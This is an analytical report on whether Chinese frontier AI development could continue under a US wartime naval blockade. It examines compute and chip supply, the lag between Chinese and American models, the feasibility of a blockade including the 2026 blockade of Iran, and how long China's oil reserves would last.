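# Whether Chinese frontier AI could keep advancing under a wartime blockade

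## What a blockade would cut and what AI development needs

A blockade uses warships and aircraft to keep merchant ships from reaching or leaving an enemy's ports. China would have much to lose because ships carry most of its imported oil, many of the materials its chip factories consume, and most of the exports that pay for both. China's AI industry ranks second in the world. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. China's AI developers include internet giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Their best-known products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and computer code and can then produce both.

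There is no direct evidence on whether these companies could keep improving their models during a war with the United States, because no such war has happened. Researchers can measure what the companies use today and where it comes from, but they can only infer what losing it would do.

### The assumed war

Suppose the United States and China are at war, and the US Navy and its allies stop or deeply cut seaborne trade with China. The US and friendly governments shut Chinese banks out of payments in dollars and other major currencies. Trains, lorries and pipelines still cross the land borders with Russia and Central Asia. A blockade by itself destroys nothing on land, so China's power stations and data centres keep working as long as they have fuel and parts.

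A distant blockade stops ships at straits and on ocean routes far from the Chinese coast, while a close blockade stops them near Chinese ports, within reach of Chinese weapons. Whether the Navy could hold either is a separate military question, but the choice affects what gets through. A blockade at the Strait of Malacca, for example, would miss ships that follow the coast to China from a Russian Pacific port.

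A blockade would work differently from the American export controls China already faces, which are legal rules about particular goods. The controls forbid sellers to ship China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, or the best accelerators, the chips that do AI's calculations. They don't restrict shipments of crude oil or ordinary solvents to China, or Chinese exports such as toys. Some controlled goods also reach China despite the rules. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

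A naval blockade stops everything a ship carries, so China would lose shipments of fuel, common chemicals and spare parts, as well as export income, on top of what it already cannot buy. The blockade may add little to the existing limits on accelerators, which are small and valuable enough to fly in or bring across a land border by lorry. In wartime, closed airspace and the seller's government would do more than ships to stop them. Chinese companies also rent computing power in foreign data centres, which they reach through cables. A government order would presumably end that access in the first days of the war.

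Chinese companies' access to rented foreign computing is already restricted in peacetime. Since 19 November 2026 they have needed an American licence to use foreign data centres with more than the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 accelerators, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by Reuters. Z.ai may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres. These are second-hand reports of company expectations, and American laboratories tightened their defences against copying at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the delay comes from lost computing alone. The reports do suggest that a cut in rented computing can affect a Chinese laboratory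 within one product cycle.

### What a frontier laboratory uses

A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the best in the world at the time. To make one, a laboratory needs accelerators, electricity to run them, software to program them, researchers, and money.

AI development involves training models and running them. A model is a very long list of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the numbers slightly. Running the model, called inference, uses the numbers without changing them to answer a request. Training begins with pre-training on large amounts of raw text, followed by post-training, in which the model practises tasks such as fixing code. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's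 share of the computing done by OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. Much of post-training consists of running the model, because it must attempt a task before the attempt can be graded, so chips that work well for inference become useful for training too.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about sixteen times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. An H100, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, has a rated speed of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ a day. At that speed, DeepSeek-V3.2 would need about 24,000 chip-days.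 Real runs reach only part of the rated speed. At a fifth of it, the same run would need about 120,000 chip-days, or twelve days on 10,000 chips. Experiments, failed runs and serving customers require additional computing.

An accelerator begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on the wafer, then cuts it into dies. The logic die does the arithmetic and can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside the logic die and supplies it with data. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of very fine wires, and the whole assembly is called the package. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

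Every stage loses some of its output, and the share that works is the yield. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, yield falls exponentially with die area and equals e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. If half of the larger dies worked, about two-thirds of the smaller ones from the same factory would. The stages also depend on one another. Working logic dies cannot be made into accelerators without HBM, and HBM is the part that limits Huawei's output in 2026.

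Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which are the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed relative to an H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so two of them count as about one H100e. Because the measure uses only rated speed, it ignores memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest, because CANN, the software that programs use to run on them, is far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

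Among the other inputs, electricity looks like China's strength. China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian argues that this helps less than people suppose, because advanced chips and memory would run out first. That seems right for peacetime, and Qian was writing about a voluntary American slowdown, during which China would keep importing fuel. A blockade would also cut fuel imports, so the order in which the inputs run short needs to be reconsidered.

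China has a better supply of AI researchers than of chips. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although many of them work in America. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Money is scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

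### Stocks, flows and three dates

Some of these inputs are stocks already in the country when the war starts, and others are flows that have to keep coming. This difference affects how soon a loss of supply hurts. If the country has S units of an input, uses u units a day and still receives r units a day, the stock lasts S / (u − r) days. In a hypothetical case, a reserve equal to 100 days of normal use lasts 250 days if rationing cuts use to 80% of normal and overland imports still supply 40% of normal use. Small changes in u or r can change the result a lot, so careful estimates for the same oil reserve can differ by months.

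| Input | Stock at the start of the war | Flow at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Chips in data centres; HBM and wafers in warehouses | New foreign chips; materials and parts for Chinese ones |
| Electricity | Power stations; fuel in tanks and coal yards | Seaborne oil, gas and coal; replacement equipment |
| Software and ideas | Code, papers and models already on Chinese disks | Updates; answers from new American models |
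| Researchers | Staff in the country | Recruits from abroad |
| Money | Savings and reserves out of reach of sanctions | Export income; foreign customers and investors |

Installed chips, unlike oil, are not consumed by use. They fail one by one and become slow relative to newer chips made elsewhere. The parts needed to make new chips do run out, as Huawei's peacetime production shows. During 2024 and 2025, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It used much of this stock in its 2025 production, and in Epoch AI's model, the rest runs out by the end of 2026.

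Inputs would run out at different speeds, so this report compares them at 90 days, one year and three years. At 90 days, nearly everything would still run on stocks, and a training run already under way could well finish. One year is long enough for lost supplies to affect products. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 the following January and K3 in July 2026, so it would normally release two models in that time. Three years is long enough for the hardware to change. Huawei's published plan goes from the Ascend 950 in 2026 to the Ascend 970 at the end of 2028, and a three-year blockade would test whether it could carry out that plan without imports. China would also have time to build substitutes, so three years may not be the worst point for every input.

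### Three meanings of "keep advancing"

For Chinese AI to "keep advancing" can mean different things. The least demanding meaning is that each new Chinese model outperforms the previous Chinese one. A laboratory with a fixed set of chips can achieve this for some time by improving its methods or just training models for longer.

Keeping a constant distance from the best American models is much harder. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, Chinese labs would have to gain 42 points during a three-year war to keep the gap from widening. By comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores about 33 points higher than GPT-4, released in March 2023. The war would presumably disrupt American AI development too, especially if it stopped chip production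 in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which still leaves the United States considerably exposed. The gap could therefore stay constant because progress had stalled in both countries.

To catch up, Chinese models would have to improve faster than American ones. They have narrowed the gap at times, but every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

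### Where Chinese laboratories stand in late 2026

The gap between Chinese and American models is usually expressed in months, as the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now equals. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with data to December 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

A later estimate from Epoch AI, for January to May 2026, puts the lag at four months, but this doesn't show that the gap had nearly halved. The estimate covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download. That restriction matters little, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the rule for catching up is generous. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to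 six months. The average gap was 8 points, or almost seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch's earlier figure for open models, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by a similar measure the gap had widened slightly.

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other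 skills. It also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April.

Test results for Kimi K3, the next Chinese flagship, supported that caution. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But it fell far behind the leading American models when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

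Other evidence suggests that public scores overstate how good Chinese models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may underrate Chinese models, because they often use versions run by outside hosting companies, which may perform worse than the original. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai's flagships have handled only text, and that a narrower model is easier to bring up to a competitive score.

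A small percentage gap in scores can represent months of development. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that appears to contradict the points above: only 2.7% separates the two countries' top models. But eight points on the ECI were about 5% of the leading score in spring 2026, and they corresponded to between four and seven months.

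By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and projects that the lag will reach nine months if American laboratories block distillation (training one model on another's answers). On the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though the index's method had recently changed. A fair estimate for late 2026 is that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best public American ones.

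The gap with the best existing models is probably larger, because American laboratories often keep their strongest systems to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag for this reason, which is its author's personal estimate. The essay also argues that Chinese laboratories stay as close as they do partly by following American ones, through distillation, cheaper second-hand training data and methods that others have already proved. It estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without that help. This figure is uncertain because it builds on an estimate by the think tank IFP, which relies on a sixteenfold American advantage in computing power and scarce evidence about distillation. If the figure is roughly right, a war that closed those channels could double the lag even if no Chinese chips failed.

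## Whether the US Navy could hold a distant blockade

Chinese laboratories would lose seaborne supplies only if American warships could keep cargo out of China. Naval officers and scholars have argued about this for about two decades, mostly with oil in mind, and they disagree partly because they mean different things by success. Most of the sceptics ask whether a blockade would force China to give in. A blockade would not have to achieve that much to affect AI. It could fail to win the war and still keep out too much of the fuel, materials and parts that AI development needs, such as solvents for chip factories.

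### Finding the ships bound for China

Most oil tankers sailing from the Persian Gulf to China pass through the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Sumatra. *Troubled Straits*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that goods worth over $2.4 trillion, or 21% of the world's seaborne trade, moved through the strait in 2024. A blockading fleet could wait at the strait's western end or farther out in the Indian Ocean. Closing Malacca alone would only delay the oil, because ships could use the Lombok or Sunda straits, which cut through Indonesia farther south, or sail around Australia. *No Oil for the Lamps of China?* (Collins and Murray, 2008), a US Naval War College study, estimated that these detours would disrupt deliveries for four to sixteen days.

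The Navy would also have to tell which ships were going to China. When Collins and Murray wrote, 52 tankers a day carried about 11.7 million barrels of oil through Malacca, roughly 3.3 million of them for China. Chinese ships carried only about a tenth of China's energy imports, so checking flags and owners would identify few of the cargoes bound for China. The Navy would have to board every tanker and read its bill of lading, which states its cargo and destination.

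Collins and Murray assume that one warship can board four tankers a day, so 52 tankers require 13 warships. If officials could check the papers electronically, six might be enough. Allowing for repairs, losses and pursuits, they estimate that Malacca would need ten warships and two supply ships. Lombok and Sunda would each need three more warships and a supply ship, for a total of 16 warships and four supply ships.

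This is a low estimate. It depends on the electronic checks and leaves out the route around Australia, which would take three more warships at the same rate. It also excludes the ships that would relieve the first group or defend it from attack. It covers only tankers. A container ship carries thousands of boxes for many owners, and no boarding party could search one at sea in a few hours.

In *Considering the Utility of Modern Blockade in a Protracted Conflict With China* (2024), Krasnicki, an American naval officer, proposes reducing the Navy's work by beginning with tankers of crude oil and liquefied natural gas, which are easy to recognise by their shape, and by keeping ships carrying Chinese exports in port. The Navy might then not need to search incoming container ships at all, since few shipping lines would send a vessel to a port it could not leave.

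Seizing a ship creates further problems. If the crew refuses to cooperate, the Navy must put its own sailors aboard, and few of them know how to run a supertanker. Many harbours are too shallow for a supertanker, and Southeast Asian governments might refuse to let seized ships anchor in their waters. The owners would press their governments to get the ship back, and once released it could try to reach China again. Turning ships away avoids most of these problems, but a tanker turned away at the Strait of Malacca can head for the Lombok Strait instead.

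Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, which border the Strait of Malacca, resist attempts by outsiders, including the United States, to administer it, according to *China's Malacca Bluff*. American ships could board tankers on the open ocean without these countries' permission, but the ships would still need supplies, especially food, from somewhere nearby. *China's Strait of Hormuz Oil Security and Escalation Playbook* (Collins, 2026) lists China's options in this year's oil crisis, one of which is to press the three governments to close their ports to blockading ships.

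### How cargo would get through

Collins and Murray note that traders sometimes resell an oil cargo up to thirty times while the tanker is at sea. A tanker could pass inspection with accurate papers for South Korea, and a trader could then sell its oil to a Chinese buyer. One tanker may also carry oil for Singapore, South Korea and China together, so seizing it would hurt two neutral countries. Forged papers would be common, especially with the Chinese government's help. China could also register its tankers in a country the United States did not want to fight.

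Other cargo would land in a neighbouring country and continue in small coastal vessels or lorries. Traders already disguise the origin of oil on a large scale in peacetime. Collins reports that oil recorded in China's import data as Malaysian or Indonesian in practice comes from Iran and Venezuela, both under American sanctions.

Britain faced the same problem in the First World War, when neutral countries imported goods and sold them on to Germany. It responded with navicerts, certificates that let approved cargoes through, and quotas based on what each neutral country was likely to consume itself. The United States could run an electronic version of this system and require ships to report their positions. But ships carrying Russian oil have already learned to fake such reports, as the researcher Eyck Freymann pointed out at a Hoover Institution seminar.

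American satellites and aircraft might still spot a tanker that turned towards Shanghai after promising to go to Busan, but by then it would be within range of Chinese missiles, where the Navy would not want to send a boarding party. Krasnicki therefore adopts a design with two rings, which he takes from a 2013 article by Sean Mirski. In the outer ring, surface ships sort neutral cargo from Chinese cargo at the straits. In the inner ring, submarines and long-range aircraft attack any ship that heads for China anyway. Without the inner ring, a distant blockade would leak badly, because cargo that had passed inspection could be resold to China. But enforcing the inner ring would mean sinking merchant ships, because a submarine cannot search or escort them.

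Neither ring would stop overland trade. The Jakarta Post's *Could the Strait of Malacca be the next global flashpoint* (2026) reports that Central Asian pipelines carry about 10% of China's oil imports. It describes the railways to Europe as costly and very limited in capacity, and the Arctic route, which avoids Malacca, as seasonal. These routes could not replace ships for bulk cargo. Only Russia could close most of them peacefully, and Collins and Murray observe that no blockade of China has ever succeeded without Russian consent.

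### Stopping ships without a shot

The British naval theorist Julian Corbett argued that the more trade a country has, the less an enemy can hurt it by attacking ships. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Beware the Allure of Blockade* applies his argument to China. The argument makes sense if warships must catch merchant vessels one at a time, since sixteen warships can inspect only a limited number, but insurance affects every ship at once.

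In 2008, hull insurance from Lloyd's of London and other insurers ended automatically if war broke out between China and the United States, Britain, France or Russia, according to Collins and Murray. Most private owners would then stop sailing to China. They could buy special war-risk cover, but it could cost 7.5% to 10% of the ship's value for each trip, or about $10 million to $13 million for a $130 million supertanker.

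However, the premium adds only $5 to $6.50 a barrel when spread over two million barrels. The Chinese government could easily pay that, and its state-owned tankers could sail without commercial insurance. Insurance would cause a sharp early drop in shipping, but some of the oil trade would return once Beijing arranged to cover the losses. Container lines would be harder to win back, since they have customers elsewhere and would not want to risk ships and crews for one market. As evidence of their caution, Krasnicki points to the companies that sent their ships around Africa when the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, fired missiles at Red Sea traffic.

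### Why the studies disagree

Collins and Murray concluded that an energy blockade would fail in anything short of a global war. Their reasoning depends on China producing most of its own oil. Chinese wells supplied over 60% of the oil China used in 2005, but Freymann later put the share at roughly a quarter. Collins and Murray also assumed that China could keep exporting, and importing everything except fuel, which would not hold under a full blockade. They called this assumption artificial and wrote that a ban on all shipping would have a far more powerful effect. Their study is therefore weak evidence on what a full blockade would do to Chinese industry, though it is good evidence on how oil gets past warships.

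Collins (2018) argues in *A Maritime Oil Blockade Against China* that even if the Navy succeeded at sea, the blockading country could find its political and economic position untenable long before the blockade had its full effect. According to The Diplomat's summary of the study, *Could the US Navy Blockade China in Wartime?*, the Navy might have to seize or sink neutral tankers, and the damage to the world economy would bring heavy pressure to end the war. China would meanwhile ration fuel, use substitutes and buy more from Russia, and its armed forces would never run out of fuel. But rationing protects the armed forces by taking fuel from civilians, so data centres and chip factories could still run short.

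Freymann and the Cambridge historian Hugo Bromley reached a similar verdict after studying five distant blockades that the Royal Navy imposed between 1770 and 1945. Shortages raised prices in the blockaded country, which gave neutral countries a reason to sell to it. American exports to Sweden rose from $2 million in the first two months of 1914 to $24 million in the same months of 1915, and much of what Scandinavia bought went on to Germany. When Britain tried to stop such trade by force, neutral countries banded together against it, as Russia, Sweden, Denmark and the Dutch did in 1780. Britain's blockade in the Crimean War went better, partly because Britain and France were the largest buyers of Russian grain and could stop buying it.

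Nicholas Lambert, a historian of economic warfare, objected at the same Hoover Institution seminar that Britain kept up its campaigns and eventually won, but Britain lost the American War of Independence. His better objection is that the five cases come from very different economies, and that by 1914 Britain's main plan had shifted from catching ships to shutting Germany out of the banking, shipping and telegraph networks that British companies controlled. Britain abandoned the plan within weeks because it did too much damage to Britain itself and to neutral countries. The United States has similar control over dollar payments today and would face a similar dilemma. Lambert nevertheless agreed that a blockade at Malacca was a bad idea.

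Many Chinese experts also doubt the danger of a blockade. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, spoke of a "Malacca dilemma" in 2003, and the phrase became a standard justification for pipelines and oil reserves. Freymann and Bromley found that, from 2007, scholars at leading Communist Party think tanks began to call the threat exaggerated. One of them, Zhao Hongtu of the Ministry of State Security's research institute, argued that blockades have often failed and that an embargo on China would affect prices for everyone because the oil market is connected.

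The argument about prices fits a partial embargo better than a wartime blockade. If the Navy kept millions of barrels a day out of China, the unsold oil would tend to lower prices elsewhere. Exporters would lose money, and the gap between Chinese and foreign prices would make a lot of smuggling profitable. So the Chinese scholars are probably right that neutral countries would help China, but they might overestimate how much consumers in the blockading countries would suffer.

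Krasnicki argues for a blockade as part of a long war. He cites the Union's blockade of the Confederacy, the Allied blockade of Germany and the American attack on Japanese shipping as campaigns that wore an enemy down over years, alongside fighting on land or in the air. He concedes that submarines are scarce. The ones needed to stop merchant ships near China are also needed to fight the Chinese fleet, so the inner ring might not exist until the Navy had won, or at least survived, the opening battles.

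### The blockade of Iranian ports

The US blockade of Iran that began in April 2026 is a real case to compare with these arguments. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. When peace talks failed, the US Navy began on 13 April to turn back ships going to or from Iranian ports. It used over a dozen warships, dozens of aircraft and more than 10,000 personnel, according to *U.S. Turns Back Ten Ships as Iran Port Blockade Holds* (Schuler, 2026).

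In the first four weeks of the US blockade of Iran, American forces redirected 67 ships, disabled 4 and let through 15 carrying humanitarian aid, according to military figures (Aydogan, *US naval blockade of Iran redirects 67 vessels in 4 weeks*, 2026). The United States lifted the blockade in the summer for peace talks and resumed it on 14 July. By 27 November it was still in force, and American forces had redirected another 158 ships (Associated Press, *US military says it disabled another ship*, 2026).

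Most captains obeyed US orders given by radio. In late July, IANS's *US forces redirect 12 commercial vessels, board two* (2026) reported that US forces had turned back twelve ships and boarded only two. US forces fired on ships that did not comply, disabling at least 15 since the spring. A June strike on a tanker killed three Indian sailors, and the head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, condemned it.

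The number of ships that got through is uncertain. After two days, the US military announced that none had. The Straits Times' *US says 10 vessels turned back in 48 hours of Iran* reported tracking data that showed at least three ships from Iranian ports crossing the Strait of Hormuz. This doesn't disprove the claim, because American warships were stopping vessels beyond the strait, and some of those that crossed later turned back. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Destroyer Turns Back Two Iran-Linked Tankers* gives better evidence against the claim, reporting that a tanker under American sanctions reached Iran with its position transmitter on the whole way.

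The Navy later turned ships back less often. It redirected the 130th ship of the resumed blockade on 5 October, according to Seapower's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026), an average of about three ships every two days from mid-July. From 5 October until late November, it redirected only about one every two days. Fewer captains may have been trying to get through, or more may have been slipping past, but the military's figures don't show which.

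The United States applied the rule based on which ports a ship used, regardless of who had bought the cargo, so it stopped Chinese-owned ships too. In April the Chinese-owned tanker Rich Starry approached the strait twice and turned around both times after American warnings. Collins reads this as a sign that Beijing was not yet ready to force a passage.

The US blockade of Iran shows that most merchant captains will obey a warship, and that Washington will fire on those who don't, even under a neutral flag. Both lessons would apply to a blockade of China. But enforcement is much easier off Iran, because the Navy watches the approaches to Iran's own ports and can see where a ship has come from, whereas a ship at Malacca could be going anywhere in East Asia. Ships entering the Gulf pose a smaller version of this problem because they could be headed for any Gulf country, and The Maritime Executive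 singles them out as harder to police. Every import that Chinese AI needs would arrive on an inbound ship whose destination is similarly unclear. The volume of traffic would also make enforcement harder, since the Navy has turned back about one ship a day off Iran, while 52 tankers a day were passing Malacca in 2008.

The blockade has also failed so far in its aim of getting Iran to reopen the strait and accept American terms. Republic World's *US Claims to Disable Palau-Flagged Vessel in Gulf of Oman* reported that in late November Iran was still threatening to break the blockade by force. That supports Collins's doubts about using blockades to end a war, even where they stop most ships.

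### How China might fight back

In 2008 Collins and Murray thought the Chinese navy could not fight its way to Malacca. It had few supply ships and little experience far from home, and its diesel submarines would need about twelve days to get there quietly. China has since opened a base in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, and keeps a naval escort force there, but it would still have great difficulty defending convoys across the Indian Ocean against American submarines and aircraft.

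China would have a better chance of disrupting the blockade closer to home. It could fire missiles at bases in the region, mine harbours, or attack the blockading fleet's supply ships. Collins and Murray's minimum force has only four supply ships, so losing one or two would quickly weaken the blockade.

Collins describes several less violent responses, such as sending many tankers at once with orders not to stop, putting armed guards aboard, or escorting them with coast guard or naval vessels. These would work in a crisis because the United States would have to back down or start a fight with China. In a war, the two countries would already be fighting, and the escorts would be targets. A Russian flag might protect a tanker better, because attacking it could bring in a second nuclear power. But even that protection is uncertain, since American forces boarded a Russian-flagged tanker off Iceland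 in January 2026.

The risk of nuclear war limits what the United States could do to stop leaks in the blockade. Krasnicki argues that a blockade is less likely than other strategies to provoke a nuclear response because it does not require strikes deep inside China. But he also proposes disrupting or destroying the overland oil pipelines, and much of that network is on Chinese soil. Collins and Murray warn that attacks there could threaten the Chinese government's survival and create extreme pressure to escalate. An American president who took this warning seriously would not attack the railways and pipelines, so China would keep its overland trade.

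### How tight the blockade would be over time

No study gives a reliable figure for the share of cargo that would get through, so any estimate for a three-year war is a judgement. In the first 90 days, cancelled insurance and fighting near the coast would probably keep most container ships and privately owned tankers away, even if the Navy inspected few of them. Smugglers would need time to find routes.

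After a year, more oil and materials would arrive through neighbouring countries, at higher prices. The blockade might also be working better by then. Lambert told the Hoover Institution seminar that Britain's restrictions on Germany in the First World War did not really begin to work until late 1916 or early 1917, more than two years after they started. Freymann and Bromley expect the opposite, that neutral countries would gradually weaken the blockade. By the third year, the outcome would depend mostly on Russia, how many submarines the United States had left, and whether American voters still supported the war.

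Leaks in the blockade would help China import specialised chemicals much more than oil. A few tonnes of a chemical can cross a border in a single lorry, whereas a supertanker is hard to hide and moving its cargo by road would take thousands of trips.

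## How long China's oil, gas and coal would last

Oil would run short first in a blockade because China imports almost three-quarters of its crude, mostly by ship, while it mines nearly all the coal it burns. Oil supplies only about 17% of China's energy, compared with 56% from coal and 9% from natural gas, according to Collins's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Energy Stockpiling as A China Strategic Warning Indicator* (2024).

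### What comes by sea

China produced 216 million tonnes of crude in 2025, or about 4.3 million barrels a day, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *China's crude oil imports fell in the second quarter* (Troderman, 2026), published by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports that imports averaged a record 11.6 million barrels a day. The EIA estimates that about 1.1 million of those barrels went into storage each day, so refineries used roughly 14.8 million.

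Pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan carry about 0.9 million barrels of oil a day, judging by Collins's figures for their total and spare capacity. Recent trade data suggest that about 0.7 million arrives by land. Chinese customs recorded total imports of 9.88 million barrels a day in October 2026, and the analysis firm Kpler counted about 9.2 million arriving by ship, according to Berliner Zeitung's *China*. Another pipeline crosses Myanmar, but its oil arrives by tanker, so a blockade would cut off its supply.

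China produced 262 billion cubic metres of natural gas in 2025 and relied on foreign gas for 40% of its supply, which implies imports of about 175 billion. Some of this comes by pipeline from Russia and Central Asia, and the rest by ship as liquefied gas. If half comes by ship, a blockade would cut off about a fifth of China's gas. China can store 29 billion cubic metres, according to Collins's testimony, and full storage would cover that loss for about four months. Coal could then replace gas in many boilers and power stations.

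Coal is the most secure of the three fuels. China mined 4.83 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in December 2025* (2026). Output fell by 3.8% in the first ten months of 2026, according to *【聚焦數據】內地10月原煤產量降幅收窄，原油產量增速加快* from the Hong Kong news service etnet. Coal-fired and other thermal generation was also falling by October, so the mines probably have some spare capacity. They have expanded quickly before, raising output by about 25% between early 2021 and early 2023.

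### The oil clock

Beijing has not revealed the size of its oil stocks since 2017. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EIA*, the EIA's estimate of nearly 1.4 billion barrels in December 2025 includes both commercial and government stocks, because Beijing has told state oil companies since 2024 to hold emergency oil in their own tanks. An analyst quoted in The Tribune's *China's oil stockpiles cushion global market volatility amid rising crude prices* gave a lower figure of 1.17 billion barrels, which excludes refined fuel.

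Oil stocks have since fallen. UA.News' *China may import over 10 million barrels of oil per day* (2026) puts them at at least 1.2 billion barrels after September. The tracking firm Vortexa counted 1.09 billion, according to *媒体：中国炼油厂10月将更多地使用进口原料* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a Bloomberg report.

Refineries cannot use all of this oil. Collins calculated in May 2026 that 1.4 billion barrels equalled 120 days of imports but would last only 60 to 90 days in practice, because refiners would cut output to protect their minimum stocks. His figures imply that between half and three-quarters of the oil is usable. For 1.2 billion barrels, that is 600 to 900 million, with a midpoint of 750 million.

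China would presumably stop exporting fuel at once. Those exports used about 1.1 million barrels a day in early 2026, so ending them would reduce what refineries need to roughly 14 million. Domestic output would cover 4.3 million of that and overland supply 0.9 million, leaving a shortfall of 8.8 million barrels a day. Without rationing, the working stock of 750 million barrels would last about 85 days, of which the export ban accounts for only about a week.

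| Cut in consumption | Consumption, million barrels a day | Shortfall, million barrels a day | Days until the working stock is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 8.8 | 85 |
| 20% | 11.2 | 6.0 | 125 |
| 35% | 9.1 | 3.9 | 192 |
| 45% | 7.7 | 2.5 | 300 |

How long China's oil would last depends most on how far it cuts consumption. With consumption already down 35%, a further cut of ten percentage points would add 108 days, while another 100 million barrels of usable stock would add only 26. A two-million-barrel supertanker getting through the blockade every three days would add about 40 days. Rebuilding stocks to 1.4 billion barrels before an expected war would add about seven weeks. The estimate also depends on the size of the usable stock, which is uncertain. At a 35% cut, 600 million barrels would last 154 days and 900 million would last 231.

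In his 2024 testimony, Collins estimated longer times: 5 months without rationing, 13 months if rationing cut consumption by 35%, and 24 months if it cut consumption by 45%. But his model assumes that China could drain its storage tanks completely and that trains, lorries and substitute fuels would contribute from the first day, though real deliveries would take time to build up.

After the working stock ran out, China's own wells and the existing pipelines would still supply 5.2 million barrels of oil a day, or 37% of normal domestic use.

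### What could replace the missing oil

Collins's 2026 paper estimates how much several substitutes could add and how soon.

| Measure | Crude oil added or replaced, barrels a day | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| More oil through existing Russian and Kazakh pipelines | 200,000–300,000 | 30 days |
| Methanol made from coal, blended into petrol | About 375,000 | 60–90 days |
| More pumping from Chinese oilfields | 200,000 | More than 90 days |
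| Rail from Russia and Kazakhstan | 250,000, rising to 400,000 | 180 days, then a year |
| A new pipeline from Russia | 700,000–800,000 | About six months at best |

The Russian pipeline is already nearly full, so most of the extra pipeline oil would require either more supply from Kazakhstan or additives that reduce friction in the pipes. The rail estimate is plausible because Russia sent China up to 228,000 barrels a day by train before the pipeline opened. Methanol contains about half as much energy as petrol, so China would need about 750,000 barrels a day to replace 375,000 of petrol. Its coal-based methanol plants can make that much, but chemical factories would have to give up some of the methanol they use. Factories that turn coal directly into liquid fuel would take years to build.

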